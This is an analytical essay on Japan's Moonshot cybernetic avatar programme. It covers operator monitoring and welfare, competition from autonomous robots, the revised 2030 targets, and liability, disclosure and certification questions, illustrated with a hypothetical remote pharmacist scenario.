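The platform also lets managers monitor operators closely. According to ATR, it tracks their activity in real time, and Osaka University's report describes a display of how busy each operator is and a record of what they do. The record is useful because the software draws on it to suggest what an operator might do next. Hagita also wants to measure operators' physical and mental health alongside their output, partly with devices inside the body. He presents this as a way to make sure that health comes before work. The data could help protect people from overwork, but an employer with access to it could also use it to decide who gets shifts.

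At a seminar the project held on the ethics of AI and robots, participants discussed how such technology can reduce people's autonomy, and whether operating several avatars could make this worse. There is little evidence on how operators fare over a working day. In one test of new controls, four of five engineers felt no strong stress after half an hour. In another, 73 per cent of 326 visitors felt no stress during about five minutes of use.

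Operators must also deal with rude customers. In Barcelona, visitors insulted, provoked or obstructed avatars about as often as people did in Japan. The researchers have responded with software that rewords abuse before it reaches the operator, while keeping the substance of the complaint.

An employer that can hire disabled people as remote operators also has less reason to make its premises accessible. KMD hopes that avatars will "transcend the physical limitations of one's birth", wording that locates the problem in the worker's body rather than in the inaccessible building. Remote work at Yoshifuji's café is easy to defend for people who cannot leave home, since a ramp at the shop would not help them, but harder to defend for a wheelchair user who could get to work and would prefer to be there with colleagues.

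## Whether AI replaces the operator, and who answers for an avatar

Employers will pay remote operators only as long as avatars need them. In a book with a preface dated February 2024, Ishiguro and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous robots were not ready for most tasks that require human-level communication, and that avatars could fill the gap. By November 2025, CSTI thought the situation had changed greatly since it set Goal 1. Its draft fifth-year assessment cites rapid progress in generative AI and the development of humanoid robots in the United States, China and elsewhere. If a robot can converse and do the work by itself, Ishiguro has to explain why an operator is still needed.

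### The case for doing without operators

The Japanese government is funding robots meant to work without an operator through Goal 3 of its Moonshot programme, which concerns robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. In November 2025 CSTI narrowed the goal's focus to general-purpose autonomous humanoids and called for a new research team. *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (Kuniyoshi, 2026) presents 14 new projects selected from 53 applicants. At the budgets planned for each type of project, they would cost about 13.7 billion yen before overheads. One team wants a humanoid to change a care patient's nappy by 2030, and another wants one to attach loads to cranes.

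An autonomous robot saves the employer an operator's wage and does not depend on a long-distance connection. Kuniyoshi, Goal 3's programme director, would like extra funding for robots that can decide what to do when communications fail. A remotely operated care robot would need some of the same ability, since it cannot just let go of a patient when the network drops.

Robots are also becoming more capable. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of AI models that can control a humanoid's whole body, coordinate several robots and adapt to a new machine in a few hours. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. Operators still have to step in when the robots fail, but they have less to do as the robots improve.

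### What a person still adds

CSTI expects avatars and AI robots to complement each other, for instance in easing labour shortages and caring for old people. Even Goal 3's new 2030 target is a prototype that completes a series of tasks at a particular site with human support. Kuniyoshi suggests that people could operate Goal 3's humanoids through Goal 1's avatar platform. The two programmes completed a common technical standard for connecting avatars and AI robots in September 2025.

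Honda leaves more of the work to the operator. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) describes a robot whose operator assesses the situation and decides what to do, while AI is meant to correct the position of the robot's hand and the force of its grip. An expert could use it to repair hard-to-reach equipment. But each robot needs its own operator, so it does little for a labour shortage beyond sparing the operator the journey. The robot Honda showed in October was a stationary prototype, which an employee operated from a control room on the same stand.

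Cooperation between operators and autonomous robots may also make the operators less necessary. Kuniyoshi's survey of foreign competitors describes how Chinese developers record people operating robots remotely and train the robots to imitate them. Hagita likewise proposes that Goals 1 and 3 share data from remote operation. Recordings of operators helping robots can help train later robots to work alone, which weakens Ishiguro's promise of jobs for people who cannot commute.

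Supervision is also harder than it sounds. In Kawai and colleagues' pilot sessions, nearly half of the operators never stepped in when they had to decide for themselves when to do so. An operator whose robots seldom fail will get even less practice. Operators' jobs are more secure where customers want a person, as at the DAWN café, because a better robot does not give those customers what they want.

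### Whether the new targets are higher

CSTI left the targets for 2050 alone and rewrote those for 2030. The Cabinet Office called this an upward revision.

| | Old target for 2030 | New target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | One person | Several people |
| Machines | Ten or more avatars | Ten or more avatars or robots |
| Work | One task | Several tasks |
| Performance | As fast and accurate as with a single avatar | No stated level |
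| Platform | Whatever operation requires | What general use requires, with safety and reliability assured |
| Avatar life: work and abilities | Anyone who wishes can strengthen their abilities for specific tasks; a proposal for a new lifestyle | A proof of concept for remote work, with avatars that could attract private investment |
| Avatar life: brain and body | No separate target | Proofs of concept for communication from imagined words or images and for treatment with few side effects, plus funding for clinical trials |

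Some of this is more demanding, because several tasks are harder than one and a shop cannot rely on a platform that strangers can break into. It is also easier to check whether a team has raised money for a clinical trial than whether "anyone who wishes" can strengthen their abilities.

But ten people who each operated one avatar could meet the new target's numbers without saving any labour. The old target required one person to run ten avatars with no loss of speed or accuracy, and meeting it would have been direct evidence that avatars let each worker do more. The programme had already beaten the old number of avatars, and CSTI dropped the part that nobody had publicly shown to be possible. I would call the new target lower, whatever else CSTI added, because the programme promises higher productivity.

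Hagita may make up for some of this, since he writes that his milestones for 2028 and 2030 now have detailed target values and methods of checking them, but his slides do not give the values. He also wants to dramatically increase both the number of operators (M) and the number of avatars they run (N). Productivity depends on N divided by M, which stays the same if both double.

Ishiguro may not be in charge of the project when its results come in. CSTI wants a younger generation to take over the projects by the eighth-year review, and Hagita told the strategy council that he plans to find successors to the current managers by 2028.

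### How much productivity avatars add

At the council's meeting on 5 March 2026, committee member Ryo Sudo, who heads the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies, pointed out that ordinary AI robots already raise productivity in many places. He asked how avatars differed and whether Hagita could quantify the difference. Hagita said he could not yet, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

Hagita did give reasons for expecting a difference. Manufacturers and food companies in the project's consortium of more than 170 companies had said that even a fully automated plant needs a way for people to supervise it when something goes wrong. They were also interested in managing the plant as a whole and in keeping work meaningful. Sudo asked again what the gap might look like in ten or twenty years. Hagita mentioned predictions, from Davos and elsewhere, that combining people with machines and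 AI could cut the number of workers to about a third. He said he would like to learn from industry how remote operation might change that ratio.

Hagita, who plans to use avatars in factories, says that workers in semiconductor and food plants can spend more than 30 minutes getting in and out of clean rooms and factories, and that avatars would save this time. An autonomous robot that stayed inside would save it too. A remote operator is useful only if the robot has problems it cannot solve, and if solving them remotely costs less than sending someone in. To answer Sudo, the programme could run the same production line with autonomous robots and on-site staff, then with the same robots and remote operators, and count every paid hour, including the hours operators spend waiting.

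Later in the meeting, Hagita said that the United States and China concentrate on autonomous robots, while remote customer service through avatars is growing strongly. He named AVITA as a success. This is evidence of demand for avatars, but not necessarily for operators, because AVITA's customer-service product lets AI answer first.

### Ishiguro's four problems

An employer might also keep an operator because somebody has to answer for what the avatar does. Ishiguro lists four problems that avatars will cause in the real world and proposes remedies for two of them.

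The first problem Ishiguro raises is anonymity. An avatar's face doesn't prove who is operating it, so he wants an authentication system. The second is that avatars give people abilities that others do not expect. An avatar might have sensors that pick up what someone wants to keep private, or be strong enough to break things that a person could not. It might also look like a historical figure or a living celebrity. Ishiguro compares powerful avatars to cars and proposes that their operators hold licences. If necessary, he would have a similar system for avatars with famous faces.

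A driving licence shows that a person can control a car, but a similar test for avatar operators would cover only part of the risk when software moves the avatar and the operator steps in only occasionally. Someone would also have to test the software, and retest it after each major update.

The third problem Ishiguro raises is that one operator can be in many places at once. Operators who use many personalities may become confused about their own, and he says only experience will show how serious this is. Customers who meet the same character everywhere may feel that it is always watching them, which could be true if the avatars share their records. The fourth problem is that people who start again under a new personality may find their relationships hard to manage. Ishiguro offers no remedy for either problem and says solutions are not yet available.

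If someone spreads lies about a shop's avatar, the operator may also suffer, even if the public has never heard the operator's name. Matsuo (2024), in *仮名・匿名で活動する主体に関する名誉権等の人格権法上の保護*, examines defamation of people who act anonymously or under a pseudonym.

### Who pays for bad advice

Suppose a pharmacist works from home and supervises eight on-screen avatars in different shops. A customer with a sore knee tells one of them that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks for a painkiller. The AI suggests ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. The software prompts the pharmacist to confirm the suggestion, but the summary on her screen leaves out the warfarin. She approves it, and the customer ends up in hospital.

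The customer cannot sue the avatar. The last chapter of the book by Ishiguro and colleagues, which Fumio Shimpo co-wrote, explains that an avatar is neither a natural nor a legal person, so the law treats it as a thing. The chapter discusses three ways of handling contracts made by software. The law could make the software a legal person, treat its acts as those of whoever uses it, or borrow from ancient Rome, where slaves had no legal personality but could still do business for their masters. The second is simplest for the customer's purchase, since the shop sold him the tablets whether or not a person was involved. But these theories are about contracts, and he also wants compensation for an injury.

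Morita (2017), in *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方*, starts from the premise that nobody can build a perfect AI. He argues that accidents often have causes on both the developer's side and the user's. He favours rules based on fault, because if one side always paid, the other would have less reason to be careful. In this case, the developer built a summary that dropped a vital fact, the pharmacist did not ask what else the customer was taking, and the company gave her eight shops to watch.

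In April, Japan's economy ministry, METI, published *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a guide to how existing civil liability applies to AI. *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026) explains that the guide separates AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on as a substitute. A semi-autonomous avatar can switch between these roles within a minute. When the pharmacist has to approve an answer, the AI is assisting her, and a court would naturally ask whether she checked it properly. If the avatar had recommended ibuprofen without consulting her, she would have had nothing to check, and the court would look instead at how the company chose, tested and monitored the system.

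A company could exploit this difference by having an operator approve everything, giving her too little time to read it, and blaming her when something goes wrong. The book's chapter calls it irresponsible for companies to put all responsibility on operators or users, and recommends remedies such as insurance. I think the company should compensate the customer first, then recover what it can from the developer. The company chose the software and decided how many avatars each pharmacist would watch, so it is in the best position to prevent the next accident.

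### Whose words the customer hears

The example so far assumes that we can tell the pharmacist's words from the software's. Ishiguro's project has also tested software that changes what operators say. In one study, 23 people operated a robot security guard and told off actors who smoked or dropped litter. Operators could speak as rudely as they liked, and the software identified their intention and produced a polite version. This reduced their workload score from about 63 to 46 out of 100. The software identified the intention correctly 96 per cent of the time, and a similar system for a fast-food cashier did so 90.6 per cent of the time.

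A wrong guess does little harm when a guard is asking someone to put out a cigarette. At the chemist's, the pharmacist might say "not with warfarin" and the customer might hear something friendly with a different meaning. He would take it as a pharmacist's advice, and neither of them would know that her warning had been lost. Only a record of both what she said and what he heard could show what happened. The book's draft guidelines recommend getting operators' consent before using records of their work, so a company would need to get that consent before the first shift.

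The speaker is even harder to identify when the operator supplies very little input, as in Ishiguro and Kanai's brain-controlled system for people with ALS. Matsuo argues in *ブレインテック・ニューロテックと AI・ロボット法* that lawyers will have to reconsider how they attribute acts and when a statement of intention is valid because of such technology. If the software makes a reply sound warmer by adding a promise, it is not obvious that the user has promised anything.

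Customers cannot easily work this out for themselves. Ishiguro says that it may be difficult to tell whether a person or an AI is speaking, and his project's software keeps an avatar's voice the same when an operator takes over. The draft guidelines say only that it is "desirable" to tell users while AI is running the avatar, which is too weak for medical advice. Our customer should know when AI is answering, whether a pharmacist has approved the answer, and which company to complain to. A notice at the entrance saying that the shop uses AI would not give him this information. The screen could change colour when a person takes over, and show the pharmacist's registration number without her name.

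### What a certificate can prove

*A Preliminary Study on Legal Issues Associated with Cybernetic Avatar Society* (Idei, Akasaka and colleagues, 2022) notes that avatars may lead to situations that existing laws did not foresee, and looks to co-regulation, in which government and industry make rules together. Shimpo's Goal 1 project is developing three checks that could support such rules. According to the project's 2022 report, they would authenticate the operator, authenticate the avatar, and certify that this operator may lawfully use this avatar.

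The project has made its most visible progress in certifying the avatar itself. *What is the Shimpo Project on Cybernetic Avatars?* (Shimpo, 2025) describes a conformity assessment scheme with standards for security, privacy and ease of operation, and a "CA Mark" for avatars that pass. The mark contains a digital watermark, tiny text, special ink and a hologram. Anyone can scan it with a smartphone app to check that it is genuine and see the avatar's registration. The project put the mark on robots in Ishiguro's Expo pavilion to publicise the scheme. JST's reviewers praised the scheme, the mark and the project's help with a new Japanese standard for managing AI systems.

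In the chemist's shop, the mark could show that the avatar had passed its assessment. If the assessors had tested summaries of conversations, they might have caught the missing warfarin. But the mark cannot show who is operating the avatar at that moment, or whether anyone is. Nakagawa, in *AI エージェント、サイバネティック・アバター、自然人の間のトラスト*, points out that trust has to hold between the person and the avatar and between the avatar and those it deals with, and warns of hijacking and impersonation. A genuine mark on a hijacked avatar would make the fraud more convincing. The published milestones of Shimpo's project include preventing hijacking, impersonation and the theft of skills recorded in an avatar by 2030.

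The project is weakest at authenticating the operator. The reviewers judged that its face authentication, used alone, fell below international standards, and they could not tell how practical its combination of several biometric checks would be. They advised measuring the technology against outside benchmarks such as those of NIST, the US standards agency. Hagita made overhauling the authentication team a condition of continuing the project.

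If the pharmacist were checked only when she logged in, she could then hand over to an unqualified relative, and the customer would see the same character and hear the same voice. The book's chapter calls for technology that continuously verifies the link between operator and avatar. Until that works, Ishiguro's remedy for anonymity can show that an avatar is registered, but not that the person giving the advice is a pharmacist.
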